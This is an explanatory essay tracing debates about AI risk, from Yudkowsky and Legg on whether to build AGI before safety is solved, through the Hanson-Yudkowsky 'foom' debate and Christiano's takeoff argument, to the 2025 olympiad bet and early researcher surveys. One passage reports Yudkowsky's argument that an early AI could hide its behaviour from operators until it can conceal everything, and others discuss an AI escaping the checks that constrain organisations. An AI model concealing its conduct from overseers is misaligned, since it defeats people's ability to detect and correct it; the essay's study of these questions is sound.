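Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who once worked for Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. He shared Yudkowsky's fears more than Goertzel did, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize for his research. Legg and Yudkowsky both thought human-level AI could arrive within a few decades and might kill everyone. But Yudkowsky decided that nobody should build it before knowing how to make it safe, while Legg decided that people who worried about safety should try to build it themselves.

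### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2001, Yudkowsky advised AI projects to keep building as long as their safety work stayed ahead of their systems' abilities. He changed his mind in late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997, worked out what they would have done, and realised they would have killed him. He had never had a program ready to run, but he took no comfort from that, because he had intended to write one.

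Yudkowsky's old arguments had looked reasonable. He had allowed for the risk of a basic mistake and given reasons for accepting it and going ahead at full speed. But someone who doesn't know how an AI will behave can't judge how much harm that ignorance may do. Yudkowsky compared this to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, where even many clever arguments for taking the step don't change whether a mine is there. Being more careful than one's rivals doesn't help either, since the best project available may still not be good enough. He decided that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

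This rule replaces the capability thresholds of the 2001 advice with a knowledge threshold. Under the rule, a project doesn't build a powerful AI until its researchers know that it will be safe. The project no longer needs a timeline or advance notice, because it will wait as long as the safety theory takes, even if that is forty years.

Yudkowsky thought few researchers could bring themselves to do this. Admitting that one isn't ready to write code lowers a researcher's status, and he suspected that losing the race felt much more real to others in the field than killing six billion people by mistake.

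Under this rule, researchers don't need to tell which stage an AI has reached, but they must judge whether they know enough. One reader asked who would check Yudkowsky's work, and how he would avoid picking people who simply agreed with him. Another objected that the same reasoning could have delayed the water-wheel, since nobody can prove that an invention is completely safe, and that someone less careful would build the thing anyway. The water-wheel is a poor comparison, because nobody had a particular reason to think it might kill everyone. The objection about someone less careful, which Legg also made, is harder to answer.

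### Legg's objection

Legg commented on the essay in 2008. He understood Yudkowsky's plan to be to find an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem and only then build a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because people who work on safety without a concrete AGI design "will probably miss some important things". He also thought that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for a solution would be unlikely to build one first.

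Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that moving faster is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. He allowed that researchers might sketch AGI designs to learn about safety, but thought even this was dangerous. Yudkowsky said that Legg was wrong to treat safety and AGI as separate jobs, because "do the right thing" isn't a module that someone can add to an AI. He saw Friendly AI as the ordinary AGI problem with the unstable solutions ruled out.

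Legg thought this made his case stronger, because Yudkowsky's small group was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and so would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers hadn't considered safety at all. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

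Nesov then conceded that if a project knew its design had even a 1% chance of working, it should use that design when disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain. On this view, a project can go ahead without being sure its design is safe, but it needs to know that going ahead is better than waiting, and that depends on its rivals.

Suppose a careful project could launch an AI now with a 20% chance that it is safe, or work for five more years and raise the chance to 80%. A careless rival's AI would have a 2% chance of being safe. If there is a 60% chance that the rival finishes during those five years, waiting gives about a 33% chance of a safe AI (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 2%). The careful project should therefore wait, even though it will probably lose the race. Launching now is better only if the rival's chance of finishing first is above about 77%.

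So losing the race is less decisive than Legg suggested, but a project can still face a rival so close that it should launch something it doesn't trust. The weakness of this reasoning is that each project relies on its own estimates. If two projects each think that they are the careful one and that the other is about to finish, both will launch at 20%. One reader similarly argued that cutting precautions because a rival is more reckless isn't always wrong, but goes wrong when people apply the argument with bias.

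### Legg's forecasts

Legg had a more definite timeline than Yudkowsky's rule required. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), his annual review of his predictions, he named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He gave a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

He expected computing power to stop being the obstacle. He thought supercomputers would reach about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second by 2020, and the first one officially did so in 2022. The remaining question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He found neuroscience encouraging because the brain seemed to learn from rewards in much the same way as some machine-learning programs. The cortex was harder to understand, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could perform the same function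 in an AGI.

Carl Shulman, who studied risks from AI, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow range when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed all the relevant fields and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted the group might be unrepresentative. When Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert on both AI and the mind who disagreed strongly, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right."

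At the end of 2011, Legg repeated the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. The mean is later than the mode because the curve has a long tail towards later dates. Earlier that year, he had given different odds to Alexander Kruel, who was emailing researchers about AI risk. Those odds were 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, if no catastrophe halted progress. A log-normal curve with Legg's mean and mode, counted from the end of 2011, gives only about 2% by the end of 2018 and less than 1% after 2050. If a safeguard would take seven years to prepare, the odds he gave Kruel made it five times as likely to be needed by the time it was ready.

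Legg told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He thought people who understood the first human-level AGI would probably scale it well beyond human level before it began to improve itself. After that, progress might be very fast or impossible.

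Legg called the question of whether safety had to come before AGI "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He argued that researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so any abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. A LessWrong reader objected that people can study a range of possible designs, check that the range is safe, and then explore within it. This answers Legg only if the first AGI falls inside the range they studied. The neural networks that companies now build are very different from the explicitly written goal systems Yudkowsky studied in 2001, which supports Legg.

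Kruel also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and apply what it learnt in one game to others. DeepMind partly met this description in 2013 with a program that learnt several Atari games from the screen, but its researchers trained a separate network for each game. Legg didn't specify how many games or how much transfer would be enough. He offered the milestone as a sign that AGI was close, and didn't say what a project should do on reaching it.

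### DeepMind

Legg had already suggested a different plan for safe AGI. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, a later LessWrong post, reproduces the main passage. He thought the Singularity Institute was betting on a single, heavily constrained effort, which meant "almost certain failure". He wanted an organisation like a venture-capital firm to back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

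"Serious progress" is a vague capability threshold. The plan also selects teams for how fast they advance, so the winning design might be hard to make safe.

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg became chief scientist and led its work on AGI safety. According to TIME, he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what might go wrong, to see how they reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers".

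Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports at the time said the founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Hassabis later said the terms also ruled out military use. Google didn't publish the board's membership, which made it hard for outsiders to tell what the board did. The reported conditions covered who could use the technology and for what, but didn't set a capability threshold at which DeepMind would have to stop.

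DeepMind gave a researcher who took the danger seriously a leading position at the frontier, as Legg had wanted. But he argued as though the race would happen with or without him, and a new project can also speed it up. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Legg had told Kruel that once the mainstream began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

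In 2023, Legg estimated a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would solve the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended. He still gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the same year. If the two are independent, his estimates imply a 15% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2028 with the problem unsolved. He also said that Google DeepMind was using much the same safety techniques as other companies for Gemini, its new model, and that "more interesting" ones might become necessary one or two generations later. Google has since released more than two generations.

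Legg's forecast still names the same year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, which reports on an interview called *The arrival of AGI* (2025). By minimal AGI he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Keeping the same year has made the forecast more optimistic, because on his 2011 curve, if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, it would have a little over a one-third chance of arriving by the end of 2028, not a half.

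Legg now also has a test for the threshold. An AI must pass a large set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. This is much clearer than "serious progress", but running the test reduces the warning time. If the search takes six months and full AGI follows three years after minimal AGI, a sixth of the warning time has passed before anyone can say that the threshold has been crossed.

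### Whether advice given late can help

Legg's 2009 plan left most of the safety work until an AGI design existed. Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn also discussed whether that could succeed, in a phone call and a series of emails that they published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute's work was useful. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

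Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what they expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky imagined people who knew nothing about bombs trying to think of ideas for a bomb squad that might not be coming. He thought such people should spend their time on something else.

In an email that June, Karnofsky argued that it is probably a waste of time to develop knowledge now if nobody can use it until AGI is possible. He expected someone to build a tool before then, such as a narrow AI, that could produce the same knowledge far more efficiently. Tallinn answered that one can't assume such a tool will appear. He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and because the event would be enormous and irreversible, he thought it was too risky to wait for better abilities.

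Karnofsky said that this estimate didn't sound unreasonable. He had used "far in the future" to mean technologically distant, because he expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to come before AGI, even if AGI came within twenty years. So the two disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than about what would happen just before it did.

The value of early work then depends on how good the tools are and how long people have to use them. Suppose the safety problem would take researchers twenty years without help, and AI tools make them ten times as fast. If the tools arrive two years before the danger, researchers can do all the work with them, and the early work adds nothing. If the tools arrive only one year before, researchers can do only half the work with them, and the world is safe only if the other ten years' worth is already done.

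Karnofsky also expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. People would decide whether to follow its plan, so he thought most of the Institute's research would be irrelevant. Tallinn thought it would be trivial to connect such a system to a program that carried out its plans, and that competition would push people to do so. Tallinn has turned out to be closer to the truth, as companies now sell AI agents that act for their users and write much of the code for new AI systems.

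MIRI (2014), as the Institute was by then called, summarised a longer argument from October 2013, when Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. In his view, the project would have needed to work from the beginning with far more concern than any existing one.

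Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behavior. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which would be very different from a system designed for safety.

Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with using an ordinary vision system inside a safe AI, because the world corrects mistaken beliefs. For example, a system that predicts things will fall upwards will soon fail. The world doesn't correct mistaken goals in the same way, so the structure that controls goals and self-modification has to be right. An adviser who joined a project late might be able to reuse some of its parts, but probably couldn't make the whole system safe by adding to it.

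Steinhardt instead saw a trade-off between technical research and persuasion. The more technical safety research people do, the later in a project they can add the results. Building safety in from the start needs the least research but the most persuasion, because someone has to convince the developers before they begin. If Steinhardt is right, early research makes late advice possible, which is a reason to do it even without knowing who will build AGI.

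Steinhardt's view describes current practice better. Developers usually train a general language model first, then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. Yudkowsky had also been too pessimistic about whether anyone would do the research. Steinhardt said there were good incentives to work out how an AI could learn what people want. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it and predicted that in thirty years the answer would still be nobody. Less than four years later, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei and Legg published a way to train AI from people's choices between examples of its behaviour. Companies later used this method to train chatbots.

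But Yudkowsky worried mainly about systems much more intelligent than people. He trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions where someone had tested it, and good behaviour in 10,000 trials is weak evidence about an AI that has since become far more powerful. Adding safety late has worked fairly well on systems that people can still test and correct, but nobody has yet tried it on the kind he worried about.

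Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky's small team and needed a whole academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he couldn't picture everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI unless somebody had already known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He expected only about a tenth of the work to concern the AI's goals and the rest to be building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing that work would also help people who didn't care about safety.

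If a project won't take advice, a government might force it to. Karnofsky thought that powerful people would readily support precautions once someone explained that a technology could threaten national security. Yudkowsky still doubted that politicians could understand the danger. His organisation, MIRI, later moved closer to Karnofsky's view. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that public discussion seemed much better after the release of ChatGPT, and that it had made policy one of its main objectives, hoping governments would prevent the development of unsafe AI more intelligent than people.

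## Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether there will be time to react

Legg planned to do most safety work once someone had a promising AGI design, and Karnofsky expected useful tools to appear shortly before AGI. Both plans need a period in which AI is capable enough to study but not yet too powerful to control. In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about whether there would be such a period. MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities.

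Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might pass a threshold, rapidly improve itself, and get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought no project would get that far ahead of the others, so everyone would see the change happening and have some part in it.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky saw history as a series of processes that improved other things but hardly ever improved themselves. Natural selection produced better animals, but with rare exceptions such as sex, the animals didn't change how natural selection worked. People invented writing and science, yet they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Discoveries have come faster because each one makes others easier. An AI that fully understood its own source code could also improve the mind that makes the discoveries, and Yudkowsky thought this would break with all earlier history.

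The usual objection is that each step up in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the ancestors of humans and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. This is evidence about the steps between apes and humans, but much weaker evidence about the steps beyond humans, which natural selection never took.

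Yudkowsky granted that such comparisons could support only rough, qualitative predictions. He also thought a weak AI would fail to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. So his argument implies a threshold, but he couldn't say where it was.

### Hanson's evidence from tools and economic growth

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He wanted to know what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

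The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood these tools long before others did, and his skilled team used them to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

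Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because improvements such as the mouse didn't do enough to make their inventors smarter. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights, because an AI that can edit its own code still has to identify which edits would help.

Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far a winner gets ahead of its competitors, including how much they learn from each other. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form, while the gains from farming and industry spread more widely. Hanson attributed the wider spread mainly to knowledge leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

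Leaks protect the others only if they happen quickly compared with the pace of improvement. Suppose every rival copies the leader after a fixed delay. The leader's advantage then depends on how often its abilities double:

| Leader's abilities double every… | Advantage if rivals copy after 1 month | Advantage if rivals copy after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| month | 2 times | 8 times |
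| week | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Hanson is right at the yearly pace, and secrecy hardly matters, but at the weekly pace a three-month delay gives one project something close to the advantage Yudkowsky feared, even though its rivals eventually learn everything it knows.

Hanson also cited the long history of growth. He counted three large, lasting jumps in growth rates, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. If changes to the improver itself matter most, he argued, human culture should have caused a much bigger jump than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused the next biggest. But the three jumps seemed to be of similar size. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with farming.

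Yudkowsky said he hadn't meant to predict growth rates, and he doubted that they measure ability. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be fewer wolves. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change of this kind to speed things up if earlier ones hadn't. The wolf example is no answer to that, because it shows only that Hanson's measure is poor. But Hanson was reasoning from three events, and none involved a mind that could redesign itself.

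Broad growth might also be fast. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be predicting an economy that doubled every month after the next great innovation, and Hanson's reply didn't dispute the figure. Such an economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If a government took two years to pass a law, the economy would double 24 times in the meantime. Hanson's argument is a reason to think a single all-powerful project is less likely, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone would have much time to react.

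### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2017) argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI so early. He compared AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in a sense smarter, but none has destroyed the world. Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics to keep them in check, rather than approving their every action or designing their motives. The people who create an organisation also have good reason to keep control of it, since they may otherwise lose their investment and face lawsuits or retaliation.

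Hanson saw no reason why these methods would no longer work for AI. He thought developers should consider the risk of losing control, but that everyone else could mostly wait because people understood so little about the designs and motives of future systems.

A foom would defeat these methods by making one system stronger than everybody who might punish it. Hanson pointed out that this requires a team with tiny resources to find a big improvement in its system's design and use the improved system to find several more. Within hours to months, it must become better than the rest of the world combined at innovation or theft, while rival AI teams improve much less. Machines could become far smarter than people, even soon, and a world full of them could grow very fast, without meeting these conditions. Hanson thought a foom far less likely than Yudkowsky did.

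The comparison with organisations is weakest where the damage is very large. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion. They would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although it would save everyone else far more than that. This problem can arise without foom, as long as the possible damage exceeds the company's value.

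People can also doubt foom and still think the work is urgent. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, gives the example of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who didn't think foom very likely but wanted work on controlling AI to start immediately. It suggests that AI may already be advanced enough for such work to be worthwhile.

Hanson kept to his position. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the effort had other uses. According to the interview's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected concrete signs of problems to appear before it was too late, and doubted that people had to coordinate anything big in advance. Hanson (2022) made the case again in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, five months before ChatGPT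 came out, and complained that nobody in the discussion had engaged with him for years.

### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for a signal

Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of advice in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. They reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

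Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because each person knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than the alarm is. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI. There might be plenty of signs that it was coming, but people would always be able to argue about them.

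Yudkowsky argued that even the people who make a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky thought people outside the leading project would be even more surprised, because they know less than those inside it. He also argued that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with today's tools, though he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

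Yudkowsky had also tested some experts' confidence. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs got 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% to 90% within two years. A few months later a new method reached about 70%, which was still below that range but much closer to it.

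The historical cases are less convincing than they look, because Yudkowsky picked people who had been too pessimistic. Herbert Simon and others in the early days of AI were too optimistic by decades, and anyone who had followed them would have prepared far too soon. Their errors are consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can time such events. But being unable to time an event is a reason to start work on it now only if the work would be useful. To show that it would be, he mostly pointed to papers listing research that people could already do.

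Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about the habit of saying "later". His organisation had found that people who planned to donate the following year often put it off again when the time came. He advised anyone who meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it even if it was bad. This takes so little effort that even Hanson would have had little reason to object.

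### What has served as a signal

ChatGPT was a partial test of the essay. Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics pointing out, almost up to the end, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Hundreds of millions of people have now had such conversations, so this sign was more public than he expected, and MIRI itself found that the discussion improved afterwards. But people still disagree about whether these systems are AGI and, if they aren't, how far off it is, so ChatGPT was much closer to ambiguous evidence than to a clear signal that AGI is near.

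One LessWrong reader noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Perhaps people could likewise choose a fairly arbitrary advance in AI and practise their response to it. This suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's argument, because even if the whole world never agrees on a signal, a company or government can choose its own and decide in advance how to respond.

Hanson was waiting only for AI systems to cause problems that people could study, not for everyone to agree that AGI was near. Yudkowsky's best reply came in 2021, when he suggested that an early system might understand just enough of its situation to avoid doing things its operators would notice and dislike. Instead of the problems Hanson expected, they would see a system that seemed to have learned how to behave, and they would probably be pleased. A system able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait,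 and only one able to hide everything would act.

This means an absence of visible problems is weak evidence of safety once an AI understands who is watching it. Less capable systems will still make clumsy mistakes that researchers can learn from.

### Christiano's slower takeoff

Yudkowsky made that reply while going through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage. He then discussed it with Christiano on 14 September 2021, and MIRI (2021) posted the exchange that November.

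Christiano thought AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. On this view, AI changes the world more before superintelligence arrives than it would in a fast takeoff, and people can see from the economy that it is coming.

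His main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits.

In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that nearly the same technology often has nowhere near the same effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano had already answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so they should find the useful abilities earlier and improve them more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution is still evidence about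 what is possible, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could build nuclear reactors.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If a pile of uranium starts with a million neutrons and the average is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. In this analogy, an AI that can just sustain its own improvement is likewise only slightly different from one that almost can.

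The comparison supports Yudkowsky's view that the change could be sudden, but not that it would come without warning. Fermi's team counted neutrons as they built their pile and could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. A sharp threshold is much less dangerous to people who can measure how close they are to it. AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does, which may be the nearest equivalent, but nobody knows how much would make AI progress self-sustaining.

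Yudkowsky didn't expect a warning from the economy. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from adding much to world output. A system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. If he is right about regulation, a project that waits for world output to double in four years could wait too long, even in a fairly slow takeoff.

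Yudkowsky also claimed that events had gone further in his direction than he had predicted in the debate with Hanson. This is partly fair, because large neural networks learn a great many tasks using a few general methods, which looks less like Hanson's thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky therefore did better on how simple the methods would be. But the networks learn from text that millions of people wrote and run on hardware from a worldwide industry, so Hanson did better on how much of the economy the methods would need.

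### The olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty finding predictions that would show which of them was right, because they expected similar things in the near future. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a four-year doubling of the world economy, but most couldn't be settled for years. They ended up making predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

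In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, earning 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's graders marked the Google system's proofs. The system had worked within the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day. The year before, Google's systems had taken two to three days to earn a silver.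 According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question settled as "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, but not by much. He had also thought gold unlikely, though he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Had there been no gold, that person should have given Christiano only about 52%. Christiano doubted that the result justified even the shift to two-thirds, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

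He had also explained beforehand why the bet would reveal little about takeoff. The area had almost no earlier trend to extend, and companies had spent little on automatic theorem-proving, so a jump there wouldn't show that jumps happen in crowded fields. Even so, he expected a gold to raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. It did remain unsolved, so Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, didn't think the outcome was clear-cut.

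The choice of problems also helped the AI systems. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI (2025), used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. It found that the five problems the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, while the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had included so many problems rated 25 or below. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 that May. If one of the five had been much harder, Christiano might have won even if AI had been just as capable.

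### How much warning there was

The contest says more about notice than about takeoff. Mowshowitz reproduces a record of the median date that forecasters gave for an AI gold:

| Forecast made in July | Median date for gold |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 |
| 2022 | 2029 |
| 2023 | 2028 |
| 2024 | 2026 |

Someone who checked the forecast only in 2021 and planned for 2043 would have been 18 years late, while someone who checked it every year would have been only a year off by 2024. This supports Yudkowsky's distrust of confident long forecasts, but it also shows that people who keep watching can get some warning, at least for an ability that a yearly contest measures.

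Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the result surprised even many researchers at the company because it came from very recent techniques. He added that people at a leading laboratory usually know what is possible months before anyone else. If that delay is normal, outsiders who wait for a public signal lose months in which they could have been reacting.

The contest also supported Hanson's view in one respect, because no project was far ahead of the others. Two large companies reached the same score in the same week by somewhat different methods, and Harmonic, a much smaller company, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. AI ability in this field rose broadly, as Hanson expected, and sooner than most people had predicted, as Yudkowsky had warned.

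Christiano admitted more openly than most that he had been surprised. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he wrote on the prediction market's page that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He said he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week just by looking at past problems. He thought people commonly make this mistake when judging tasks in their own field.

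Hanson's advice to wait is a much weaker reason for delay now than it was in 2017. He wanted people to hold back until they understood AI systems better and could see real problems, and capable systems now exist for them to study. Someone could still argue that today's systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for this to help, but that is an argument about which work to do rather than whether to wait.

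## What AI researchers said when asked, 2009 to 2023

Unlike Hanson and Yudkowsky, most AI researchers had not spent years thinking about AI risk, and for more than thirty years after Michie's poll hardly anybody asked them about it. Between 2009 and 2023, a professional society, a blogger, two philosophers and a research group, among others, questioned AI researchers. They asked different people about different things, which explains many of the differences between their results.

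### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly that worry about superintelligence was misplaced. After months of emails and calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

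The chairs of the AAAI panel chose Asilomar for its meeting partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the two situations were very different. The biologists had just learnt to modify genes and had recently paused their experiments, while AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

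The panel took no poll and gave no dates. Its interim report describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. The members nevertheless wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help judge how likely one was. This went further than the Serbelloni group, whose joint conclusion had recommended nothing.

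The panel also suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". This is hard to reconcile with its call for research, because a panel that thinks an event still needs defining has a weak basis for telling people it is unlikely. The members were more cautious about crime, and wanted work on defences to start before criminals or hostile governments used AI in malicious software, though they knew of none doing so.

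In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled a general feeling among a panel of the field's leaders in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but not urgent action. About five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to see it as urgent. Nothing had gone wrong in the meantime, and the main reason for the change was that machines had begun to see and hear, which let researchers connect decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. The advance came from neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted it. He said researchers still didn't agree on what to do.

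### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, who had questioned Legg in 2011, sent similar questions to many other researchers. He posted the answers on LessWrong under the name XiXiDu, beginning that June with *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011). *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his standard email, in which he said that he was neither a journalist nor an academic and wanted to learn how researchers saw the risks.

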